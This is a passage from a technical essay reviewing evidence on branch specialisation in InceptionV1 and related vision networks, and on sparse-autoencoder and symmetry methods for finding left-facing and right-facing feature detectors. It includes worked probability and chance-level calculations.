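The fractions shrink because each place in the branch can go to only one unit. For mixed3a, the product of the fractions from 32/256 to 24/248 is about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. For mixed3b, the product from 96/480 to 67/451 is about $1.7 \times 10^{-23}$. Voss and colleagues state only that the probabilities are below $1/10^8$ and $1/10^{20}$. Both bounds are correct, though the second is about 600 times the calculated probability.

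The calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the categories before they looked at the branches, but it isn't clear that they did. They credit the discovery to browsing units in an early version of Microscope, and someone who notices a branch full of curves may then define "curve-related" to fit. The category includes curves, double curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes and more, but excludes boundary detectors. Many boundary detectors share parts with curves, and the branch contains a disproportionate number of them, though apparently not all.

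Even so, a flexible definition can't plausibly explain the counts. If the team had wrongly left out three black-and-white detectors in other branches of mixed3a, the chance of finding at least nine of the twelve in the 5×5 branch would still be only about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. If the team had tried a thousand categories on each of the four branches and reported the best result, that would multiply the original probability by at most 4,000, to about one in 100,000.

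A second assumption, which matters more, is that each unit lands in a branch independently of the others. If the 30 curve-related features came in five families, and each family landed in a single branch, the chance that all five ended up in the 5×5 branch would be about $0.2^5$, or one in 3,000. But branch specialisation means that related features tend to land together. The tiny probabilities are therefore good evidence against random scattering, though they don't reliably show how strong the specialisation is.

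The calculation also assumes that every branch can hold every feature equally well, but a branch's design can restrict its features before any training. A 1×1 convolution can't assemble a curve from segments that lie side by side, and the pooling branch discards positions within each neighbourhood before its own 1×1 convolution. If we compare only the 3×3 and 5×5 branches of mixed3b, the curve detectors had 288 possible places instead of 480, and the probability rises to about $1.4 \times 10^{-16}$, which is still far too low to attribute to chance.

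### Filter size, narrow channels and a feedback loop

Voss and colleagues suggest that features group by type because of a feedback loop between the two halves of a branch. If the first half happens to carry slightly more information about curves, curve detectors form more easily in the second half. Training then adjusts the first half to supply still more information about curves. A colour detector would more easily form elsewhere, because this branch would supply less of the information it depends on. They present this as an intuition and don't test it.

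The channel counts make the loop plausible. According to Szegedy and colleagues, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b reduces its 256 input channels to 32, and all 96 of its units take their input from those 32. The 3×3 branch keeps 128 channels for 192 units. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch reduces 192 channels to 16, while the 3×3 branch keeps 96. Units in the 5×5 branch therefore have few input channels to share, which should favour units that can use the same ones.

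*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) offers some support from a much simpler system. Béna and Goodman trained pairs of small recurrent networks, or modules, that each received a picture of a digit and exchanged information through a limited number of connections. With about 11% of the possible connections between them, the modules specialised only weakly, so having separate modules was not enough to produce strong specialisation. Specialisation was stronger when the modules were small and had few connections, and when the two digits varied independently. When both modules received both digits, as all branches of an Inception block receive the same input, specialisation was weaker overall and depended mostly on whether a module was too small to handle both digits alone.

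Voss and colleagues point out a confound in the InceptionV1 counts. The 5×5 branch is small and also has the largest filters, so curve detectors may be concentrated there because they need a wide view. They reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers that work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size were the whole explanation, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve detectors and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does.

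This is a reasonable reply to the simplest version of the objection, but it rests on one comparison between two blocks. Filter size could still limit which features a branch can learn, while the feedback loop determines which of those it does learn. In both blocks, the branch with the largest filters also has far fewer intermediate channels than the 3×3 branch, which is another confound. AlexNet is better evidence that branching itself matters, because its two halves have the same filter size and the same number of units. A cleaner test on InceptionV1 would be to give every branch the same filter size and number of intermediate channels, retrain the network several times, and count the features in each branch again.

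### The same division in networks without branches

Voss and colleagues report that the colour split recurs when AlexNet is retrained, in other architectures whose first few layers they split in two, and in such split models trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They don't say how many runs each result is based on. They also say that branches for curve detection seem to be common, but they call this anecdotal, since the 5×5 branch of mixed3b is the only one they characterised carefully.

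They suspected that branches merely expose a division that ordinary networks have too. To check, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of networks that have no branches there. They replaced the weights with their absolute values, which removes the difference between excitation and inhibition and leaves only how strongly two units connect. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern assigns a number to every unit in both layers, and units with similar numbers tend to have similar connections.

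For example, suppose two colour units and two edge units feed two colour units and two edge units in the next layer, with weights of size 3 within each kind and 1 between the kinds:

$$|W| = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest pattern gives all four units the same number and only reflects the average weight. The second-largest gives +1 to the colour units and −1 to the edge units, so it separates the two groups. If we first subtract the average weight, 2, from every entry, this second pattern becomes the largest.

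In InceptionV1, the largest factor separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to be frequency, meaning how fine a pattern a unit prefers. The result was the same after training on ImageNet and on Places365, a version of the scene collection. (In a matrix with no negative entries, the largest pattern can't give the two groups opposite signs. The credits of *Branch Specialization* describe the experiments as principal component analysis, which normally subtracts averages first, so the team may have done that here.)

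A decomposition always produces a largest factor, even when the units vary smoothly and don't form separate groups. Voss and colleagues got more convincing evidence by testing the prediction that, if frequency is the second factor, a network with more than two branches should divide its features by frequency as well as colour. They built a small ImageNet model with four branches in the first layer, and the branches specialised in high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour features.

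Tamura later found a similar result with three streams. One held colour detectors for coarse patterns, and the other two held nearly colourless edge detectors with average preferred frequencies of 0.90 and 2.31 cycles per filter. A two-stream ResNet26 also split clearly by colour, with median colour indices of 0.027 and 0.43. In a two-stream VGG11, the medians were 0.00082 and 0.022. This difference was statistically significant, but both streams were almost colourless. Each of these three results comes from a single trained network.

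Colour and frequency are related, however. In all 16 of Tamura's two-stream AlexNets, colour-selective filters tended to prefer coarser patterns, so branches that specialise by colour or frequency will tend to differ in both.

Residual networks can also be seen as having branches. A residual block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. With two blocks that compute $F_1$ and $F_2$, an input $x$ becomes

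$$x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big)$$

The second block can use the first block's output, but it can also use $x$ directly. If it mostly uses $x$, the two blocks work more or less in parallel. Voss and colleagues report that in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, residual blocks typically specialise, and they suggest that the exact order of the blocks matters less there. They give no counts or examples, so the observation still needs to be checked.

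### Why identical branches come to differ

Filter size can't explain specialisation when every branch has the same design. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied networks that add up the outputs of $M$ identical branches, $f(x) = v_1(x) + \dots + v_M(x)$. The branches differ only in their random starting weights. For a weight $w_k$ in branch $k$, the gradient of the loss $L$, which tells the training procedure how to change the weight, is

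$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^{T} \frac{dL}{df}$$

The factor $dL/df$, which Brokman and Gilboa call the collaborative part, measures the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch. The other factor, the distributive part, depends only on the branch's own response. Once some branches handle a picture well, the shared error is close to zero, so the remaining branches get almost no gradient to learn that picture too.

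They also looked at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how a change in one weight alters the gradient for another. With a squared loss, the entry for weights in two different branches $k$ and $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_k\, \partial w_l} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^{T} \frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w_l}$$

For a given picture, the Hessian entry for two weights in different branches is zero whenever one of the branches is insensitive to changes in its weight. If different branches respond to different pictures, the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, with one block per branch, and each branch can converge without affecting the others. Brokman and Gilboa observed this pattern in a trained classifier. Their explanation of how training produces it is a conjecture that assumes the gradient vanishes for every picture, whereas ordinary training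 only has to make the average gradient vanish. A nearly block-diagonal Hessian could also be a result of specialisation rather than its cause.

The classifier had 16 branches, each a slimmed-down ResNet18 with about 80,000 parameters. It sorted the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Some branches specialized in particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. In a toy regression problem, adding more branches barely changed the number that were active.

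For horses, deer and large birds, this classifier computed something close to a union over cases. Branch 10 was most confident about close-ups of heads, branch 14 was most confident about pictures of the whole body, and the network added their outputs. This shows that training can put two views of the same category in different branches, at least when the branches are complete small networks that meet only at the end. The evidence covers only the top 2% of test pictures by each branch's confidence, so it doesn't show how the branches respond to more typical pictures.

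Brokman and Gilboa also trained an image generator with nine branches. For faces, the branches' outputs separated into components such as shiny reflections, diffuse light, colour hue and texture. For animals, the components included fur textures, colour patterns, whiskers with contours, and eyes with nose. The researchers used some of these outputs to outline cats' eyes, although the training images were labelled only as cat, dog or wild animal. These results are weaker evidence of spontaneous specialisation than those from the classifier, because in the main version a learned preprocessing step gave each branch a different filtered version of the picture. Without that step, all branches received the same picture, and the decompositions were similar but of lower quality.

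Theory on simpler networks gives a more exact account of why one branch might take over a feature. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, analysed parallel branches with no ReLU. (Their "pathways" are branches in the sense used here.) In a stripped-down version, each branch multiplies a feature by $D$ equal weights in a row, so branch $a$ contributes $p_a^D$ and branch $b$ contributes $p_b^D$. Each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other weights in its branch, and so

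$$\frac{dp_a}{dp_b} = \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{D-1}$$

Suppose the starting weights are 0.11 and 0.10 and training continues until the two contributions add up to 1. The final shares then depend heavily on depth:

| Weight layers in each branch | Share of branch $a$ | Share of branch $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes specialisation as a race between branches. It occurs if one branch finishes learning a feature before the other has properly begun, which is more likely when the starting weights are unequal.

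The size of the training steps also affects how a feature is divided among branches. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that a solution with the whole feature in one branch is sharper than one that spreads it across branches, meaning that the loss rises more steeply around it. Sharing a feature equally among $H$ branches of $D$ layers multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/D - 1}$, which is about 0.54 for two branches of 20 layers. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. With large steps, one branch holds more of the feature than the others early in training, but then the weights begin to oscillate and part of the feature moves to the other branches. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small network with a nonlinear activation function.

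This theory fits InceptionV1 poorly. A 5×5 branch has only two layers of weights, and at that depth a small head start stays small and spreading a feature out doesn't reduce the sharpness. Even with more layers, branches in these linear models would compete for each feature separately, so one might take over an S-curve and another a spiral. The theory can explain why a feature ends up in one branch, but not why 30 related features end up in the same one. Explaining that requires something like the shared inputs of the feedback loop.

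### Specialisation in newer networks

Recent vision networks with parallel branches give mixed results. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) studied a convolutional mixture of experts, in which a small gating network sends each picture to two of 4, 8 or 16 parallel branches, or experts. They trained ten copies of the network for each number of experts, without class labels. A division between living and non-living things appeared reliably across the copies.

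They also found that the pictures sent to an expert are a poor guide to what it computes. One expert seemed to specialise in deer, but on a wider set of pictures it responded to grainy, fine-scaled texture. In the four-expert model, 66 properties that people use to compare objects, such as "animal-related" or "metallic", explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the gating network's preferences, but only 13% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. The names researchers give to branches, and the categories they count in them, may likewise be a poor guide to what the branches compute.

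*ParVL* (2026) reports less specialisation in a model for pictures and text with four parallel vision branches and four parallel language branches. The researchers tested all 16 pairings. Averaged over the four language branches, the vision branches scored between 38.6 and 39.1 on general tasks and differed by only 0.1 points on reading text in pictures. Similar scores don't rule out different features, but the researchers declined to call any branch an expert without evidence from several training runs. *ReGraph* (2026), however, cites a 2021 experiment in which two similar branches did specialise when trained on a shared prediction task, coming to resemble the two main visual streams of the mouse brain.

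### Left and right are a different question

None of these counts shows that left-facing and right-facing detectors occupy different branches. Voss and colleagues counted colour and curve features, and nobody in this literature seems to have counted features by facing direction. Their data suggest the opposite, because all the S-shape and spiral detectors in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which must therefore contain both members of any mirrored pair among them.

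Because of the feedback loop, the same should be true for dogs. Left-facing and right-facing head detectors have mostly the same inputs, such as fur, eye and snout detectors, and in the dog head circuit the inputs to each also inhibit the other. Units that share so many inputs should form in the same branch. Using sparse autoencoders, Bozoukov reports left-facing and right-facing animal features together in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c.

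It would be easy to list the mirrored pairs of animal detectors in a block and count how often both members are in the same branch. In mixed4b, two units picked at random share a branch about 32% of the time. The share for mirrored pairs would be close to zero if the two pathways ran through separate branches, and well above 32% if related features were grouped in the same branch regardless of direction.

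## Looking below single units with sparse autoencoders

Counting mirrored pairs assumes that each left-facing or right-facing detector is a single unit, but superposition can spread a detector over several. Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C. A left-facing head activates A and B, a right-facing head activates B and C, and a car activates A and C. Someone who studies the units one at a time will see that A and C look polysemantic and B looks like a union over cases. They will find no oriented detector, although the layer as a whole distinguishes all three inputs.

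Researchers usually recover features from such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a convolutional network, the autoencoder works on one position of the picture at a time. For mixed4b its input is a vector $x$ of 512 activations, one per unit, which it approximates as

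$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The direction $d_i$ is a list of 512 numbers that gives each unit's weight in feature $i$. The activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary has more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active for any one input.

In the ordinary form, an encoder computes the activations and a decoder rebuilds the input from them:

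$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_i$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every active feature in proportion to its activation.

In the example above, the left-facing head is the vector (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild it from two features, one for A and one for B, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one feature with the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is lower with the single feature.

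The ordinary form has a practical weakness, which is that many features may "die" and never activate. The top-k form reduces the problem by dropping the penalty and fixing the number of active features:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone.

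A sparse autoencoder gives a compact description of the activations, but later layers may not rely on that description. Its features do tend to be easier to interpret than raw units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues had people rate features and raw units from a vision transformer without knowing which was which. The raters, who included 16 people from outside the field, found the features more interpretable in every layer.

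### Curve detectors that no unit represents

Curves were a natural first test because researchers already knew InceptionV1's curve units well. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten of these units in mixed3b, each with its own preferred orientation. Together the units cover most of the circle, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. The researchers noted that some "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps.

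Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, with eight features for each of the 96 units. Gorton then drew artificial curves at many orientations and radii and recorded how the features responded. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations that no unit responded to.

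The autoencoder also separated features that a single unit mixes. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, and Gorton's autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton selected these examples and believes they are representative, but doesn't try to defend that claim systematically.

A network may detect both facing directions even if only one has its own unit. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), briefly mentions unit 372 in mixed3b, which appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. If no unit turned out to detect right-oriented whiskers, the network could still have a feature for them spread over several units.

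### One unit, two curves

The most useful case for the dog question is unit 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector. Gorton found that it is mainly involved in three features: a left curve, a right curve and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features grew.

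This suggests that unit 359 holds two separate features, but the penalty would also split a single feature that really did cover both curves. Suppose unit 359 responds to both curves, a second unit only to left curves, and a third only to right ones, so that a left curve gives (1, 1, 0) and a right curve (1, 0, 1). If the autoencoder keeps a double-curve feature, the penalty is 2 for each curve, because a second feature has to indicate which curve it is. With a separate feature for each curve, the penalty is 1.41. The more heavily the penalty is weighted, the more the autoencoder's loss falls when it drops the double-curve feature.

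The same arithmetic applies to features other than curves. Suppose unit 418, which joins the two directions in the dog head circuit, is active around the same positions as the direction-specific units 429 and 443. An autoencoder would then reduce the penalty by learning a left-facing head feature and a right-facing one, each including a share of unit 418. This would split unit 418, even though it is about as good a candidate for a real union as anyone has found. So the split of unit 359 shows that the layer as a whole can distinguish the two curves, but not that they share a unit by accident.

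The better place to look is the next layer. If a unit is a true union, some later units should use its response as it stands and treat both cases alike. If two unrelated features share a unit, later units should draw on other units to separate them. For a later unit with weights $w$, the comparison is between $w \cdot d_L$ and $w \cdot d_R$, the effects of the two features on it. With the curve vectors above, scaled to length 1:

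| Later unit's weights $w$ | Effect of left curve | Effect of right curve |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 |

The first later unit uses the union, and the second undoes it. One could check across a whole layer whether the two effects agree more often than for random pairs of features. For a mirrored pair, one would first have to flip one grid of weights, and the ReLU inside each branch complicates the sum. Gorton didn't trace what later units do with unit 359, so we don't know whether they use the union or undo it.

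### A continuous feature cut into pieces

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve units and Gorton's curve features are both fragments of one continuous representation, rather than separate cases or unrelated features. Their autoencoders activate whole blocks of directions together, so one feature can have several dimensions. On InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation.

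As a curve turns through an angle $\theta$, the block's output traces a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into harmonics, which are parts that repeat once, twice or more often per full turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A simplified version needs only $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta)$ responds only within 60° of its preferred orientation, like an ordinary curve detector. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos 2\theta)$ responds equally at 0° and 180°. Fel and colleagues say that units whose responses repeat every 180° use this second harmonic. Unit 359 could be one of them if its two curves are opposite each other, but they don't test it.

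They support the general argument with artificial data, made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. A standard top-k autoencoder broke the shapes into fragments, and its best-matching features explained about 53% of the variance each shape contributed. The block versions explained 93% to 97%. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, likewise start from evidence that many concepts lie along continuous, low-dimensional shapes, whereas autoencoders often assume independent directions. This work is evidence that an autoencoder can turn a continuum into apparent cases, so finding separate left-facing and right-facing features wouldn't prove that the network has exactly two cases.

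A dog's head can turn continuously too. Let $\varphi$ be its angle, with 0° for a head facing the camera and ±90° for the two profiles. If the oriented detectors compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sin\varphi)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\sin\varphi)$, their sum is $|\sin\varphi|$, which repeats every 180° just as the second harmonic does. A feature that combines two separate cases could therefore respond to profiles almost identically to one that tracks a continuous pose. Rendered heads at many angles might distinguish the two by showing whether the layer's activations move along a smooth path or jump between two groups. Nobody seems to have tried this on InceptionV1's dog detectors.

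### How much of a feature lies in one branch

Sparse features also complicate the counts of units per branch, because a feature can draw on several branches. Gorton first trained on single branches, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed this was often wrong. The share of a feature in the 5×5 branch ranged from nearly 0% to about 80%, and many features seemed to spread across branches. The most concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with the original unit counts. In preliminary runs, mixed4e looked similar, while most features in mixed5b were more spread out.

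To interpret such percentages, we need to compare them with chance. In a layer of $N$ units, each unit accounts on average for $1/N$ of the squared length of a random direction, so a branch of $K$ units accounts for $K/N$. If the direction has length 1, the part inside the branch has length about $\sqrt{K/N}$. The two measures differ a great deal for a small branch. In mixed3b, where the branch has 96 of the 480 units, chance gives 20% of the squared length but about 45% of the length.

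Gorton's 80% is well above both. If it is a share of length, it equals 64% of the squared length, more than three times the chance level. For random directions, the squared share would have a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, even with negative weights left out, as in Gorton's analysis.

However, real features may depend on far fewer units than random directions do, which makes extreme shares more common. A feature that depends equally on ten randomly chosen units would have at least seven of them in the 5×5 branch about once in 1,300 cases, or about three times in a dictionary of 3,840 features. The 80% figure alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but chance less easily explains why curve detectors in particular are at the top.

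### Left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b

Bozoukov is the only source that uses sparse features to connect facing direction with a branch. This five-page workshop paper uses top-k autoencoders on blocks mixed4a to mixed4e, each trained on all branches of a block together. Each dictionary has 16 features per unit, or 8,192 for mixed4b, and 32 features are active at each position. To avoid spending computation on backgrounds, Bozoukov used the ten positions with the largest activation vectors in each ImageNet picture. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion vectors. If the pictures were the 1.28 million in the ImageNet contest's training set, there were about 12.8 million different vectors, each used about 80 times.

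The left-facing and right-facing animal features that Bozoukov found in mixed4b are both mainly in the 5×5 branch. They feed the same animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. Bozoukov used a different method, but finding both directions in one branch fits the circuit read by hand.

The evidence is thin, though. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full list of features, so we don't know how many direction-specific features mixed4b has or how many lie mainly in other branches. The descriptions also mix direction with position. Some of the "orientation" features are for animals on the left or right side of the picture, and mirroring a photograph changes both which way an animal faces and which side it is on. Separating the two would also require shifting the animal without mirroring it.

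It is unclear what the feature that supposedly joins the two directions detects. A figure caption calls it a detector for animal faces, but the main text says it responds to animals near the bottom of the picture. Both could be true, but only the first would mean that it joins the two directions as unit 418 does. The labels are based on optimised images and photographs that activate the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that explanations based only on top-activating pictures can fail when a feature depends on more of the image than the spot where it is active.

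The evidence for links between blocks is weaker still. To find a link, Bozoukov removes the activation vector most related to a feature, finds the vector in the next block that changes most, and picks the feature there with the highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align). But removing a whole vector also removes up to 31 other features active at that position. And some feature will always have the highest similarity, even if it is unrelated to the left-facing feature.

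*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows a cleaner procedure on an aircraft classifier. Sharma sets a single feature to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network. For comparison, Sharma suppresses a random feature instead. Sharma also passes the activations through the autoencoder without editing any features, to measure the damage from imperfect reconstruction. The same steps would work for the left-facing feature in mixed4b, measuring the change in the mixed4c feature.

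Bozoukov also presents two-dimensional maps of the feature directions in mixed4b and mixed4c, in which animal features form a ring around the others. The maps are weak evidence for a connection, because the two blocks have different units and the mapping method, UMAP, can distort shapes.

Then there is the number for localisation. Bozoukov writes that the 5×5 branch makes up "around 40%" of the mixed4c feature's total norm and concludes that the feature is specialised to that branch. The chance levels are:

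| Block | Units in 5×5 branch | Chance share of squared length | Chance share of length | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% | up to about 80% (Gorton) |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% | around 40% (Bozoukov) |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% | 40% to 60% for animal parts (Bozoukov) |

"Norm" normally means length, and 40% of length is barely above chance. Random directions would have shares of about 35%, give or take 3 percentage points, and the highest of 8,192 would be roughly 46%. If Bozoukov instead used squared length, 40% is more than three times the chance level and good evidence of specialisation. Bozoukov doesn't specify which. The 40% is for the mixed4c feature, and the text gives no such figure for the two direction-specific features of mixed4b.

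The animal-part features in mixed4d do better, since 60% is clearly above chance under either interpretation. Bozoukov takes their range to mean that 5×5 units represent a majority of these features, but 60% of the length is only 36% of the squared length.

A fairer baseline than a random direction would keep each feature's actual weights but shuffle which units they belong to, to account for features that depend on only a few units. Scaling each unit by its typical activation first would also help, in case the units in one branch are more active than those in the others.

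### Facing direction in newer vision models

Work from 2026 on sparse features in other vision models doesn't seem to have produced a better example. Sharma describes features for landing gear, cockpits, windows and wing struts, but none for planes facing a particular way. *IRIS* (2026) uses autoencoders to measure what fraction of a vision transformer's features are selective for orientation, a term from visual cortex research that refers to the angle of an edge rather than the direction an object faces.

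The nearest thing to a pose feature comes from an image generator. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe how moving through one block in Stable Diffusion XL produces pictures of hats whose orientation, brim and crown change smoothly. Orientation here is a position within the hat feature. There are no separate detectors for hats facing left and right, though an ordinary autoencoder might well have produced some.

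Kim and colleagues' set of about 6,600 labelled features from three vision transformers includes curve detectors that together cover all angles. Other features in the set respond to particular rows, columns or patches of the image, so it is worth checking whether a feature responds to position before calling it direction-specific.

### Learning a feature together with its mirror image

An ordinary autoencoder treats a left-facing head and a right-facing head as unrelated features, and the researcher has to match them up afterwards. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds the matching into training. A group crosscoder receives a layer's activations $a(I)$ at one position of an image $I$, and has to predict the activations at the corresponding position for every transformed version of the image:

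$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\, a(I) + b_e), \qquad \big[a(gI) : g \in G\big] \approx W_d\, f + b_d$$

$G$ is the set of transformations, here 16 rotations and their mirrored versions, so each feature has 32 directions, one for each version of the image. Comparing these directions shows how the feature behaves under each transformation. For example, if the direction stays the same when the image is turned by 180°, the feature doesn't distinguish the image from its rotated version.

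Gorton applied the method to mixed3b. The features fell into groups that largely match the families researchers had defined by hand, with clearer boundaries than in an ordinary autoencoder. The blocks for curve detectors matched again only after a full turn, while those for a line detector matched after half a turn, as their shapes would suggest. Gorton did not apply the method to the later layers, which contain the dog-head detectors.

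Dogs would not need the rotations, so each feature would have only two blocks, $d$ for the original photograph and $d'$ for its mirror image. A joined head detector should have $d \approx d'$, while a left-facing detector's $d'$ should resemble the $d$ of its right-facing partner. Sorting the features of mixed4b by the similarity of $d$ and $d'$ would list both kinds without anyone picking units by hand, and the list could include the branch shares of each pair.

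Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, take a different approach. They train an autoencoder to give the same features for an image and its transformed versions, and separately learn a matrix $M$ that predicts how the layer's activations change:

$$a(gI) \approx M\, a(I)$$

The test images showed simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells, rotated by quarter turns and, in some tests, flipped. For the shapes, a learned matrix explained more than 97% of the variation in the transformed activations. Assuming that the activations stayed the same explained only about 18% to 20% in one convolutional network, but 95% in a pretrained vision transformer, so the matrix could add little there. The gain was also small for galaxies, from 91–92% to 94–95%.

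Classifiers generally did better with the output of equivariant autoencoders than with that of ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders, even though the equivariant autoencoders often reconstructed the activations less accurately. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, including in InceptionV1.

Erdogan and Lucic didn't study animals, and their features would be a poor way to look for a union over left and right, because training forces the two directions into the same features whether or not the network joins them. The matrix is more promising, since it describes the network itself. Ignoring the spatial layout, a mirrored pair of units should appear in it as a swap, and a unit that responds equally to both directions should map to itself:

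$$M_{\text{pair}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{joined}} = 1$$

Fitting one such matrix to each block of InceptionV1, using photographs and their mirror images, would show where in the network units stop swapping with each other and start mapping to themselves.

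## Training experiments on mirrored views

Most of the evidence comes from examining trained networks. It shows that left-facing and right-facing detectors exist, but not what in the training leads later units to treat them alike. The labels are the obvious candidate, because ImageNet gives a whippet the same label whichever way it faces. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training the same small architecture twice on the same pictures, once with the same label for a picture and its mirror image, and once with different labels. The later layers treated left and right views of an object alike when the labels matched, but largely did not when the labels differed.

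The mechanism they propose needs only units whose activations move to the mirrored positions when the picture is mirrored, followed by a step that ignores position. Unlike the dog head circuit's union over cases, it does not need pairs of oriented detectors.

### An index for mirror symmetry

A unit has mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning if it responds about equally to the left and right profiles of a head but differently to the front. To measure this, the researchers used 225 3D models, 25 in each of nine categories: cars, boats, faces, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruits and flowers. They rendered each model from nine angles, from −90° (left profile) to +90° (right profile) in steps of 22.5°. The test resembles the one Olah and colleagues suggested for dog heads, but it uses other objects and another network.

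For one object and one layer, let $D_{j,k}$ be the dissimilarity between the layer's responses to views $j$ and $k$. It equals one minus the correlation between the two lists of activations, after rescaling each unit to have the same mean and spread over all the pictures. With $n$ views numbered from left to right, view $n+1-k$ is the mirror image of view $k$. The mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning index is the correlation between $D$ and a copy with its columns in reverse order:

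$$\text{index} = r\big(D, D^H\big), \qquad D^H_{j,k} = D_{j,\,n+1-k}$$

The researchers left out the frontal view because mirroring doesn't change it and including it would inflate the correlation. They averaged the index over the 25 models in each category.

Three views are enough to see how this behaves. Suppose the frontal view is at distance 1 from each profile and the two profiles are at distance $m$ from each other. Then

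$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & m \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ m & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^H = \begin{pmatrix} m & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & m \end{pmatrix}$$

The middle column stays where it is. Without it, the index is the correlation between the lists (0, 1, m, m, 1, 0) and (m, 1, 0, 0, 1, m).

| Distance $m$ between the profiles | Index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 |

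At $m = 0$ the layer can't distinguish the profiles at all. At $m = 2$ the profiles are the two most different views, as expected if the response changes steadily as the head turns. The layer in the row for 0.4 has a high score but still carries a good deal of information about which way the head faces, so a high score doesn't show that a layer lacks this information.

The index also does not depend on the overall scale of the distances, so a layer that hardly responds to viewpoint can score 1 if its weak response is symmetric. If that response is only noise, the index is close to zero.

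### What AlexNet does with nine views

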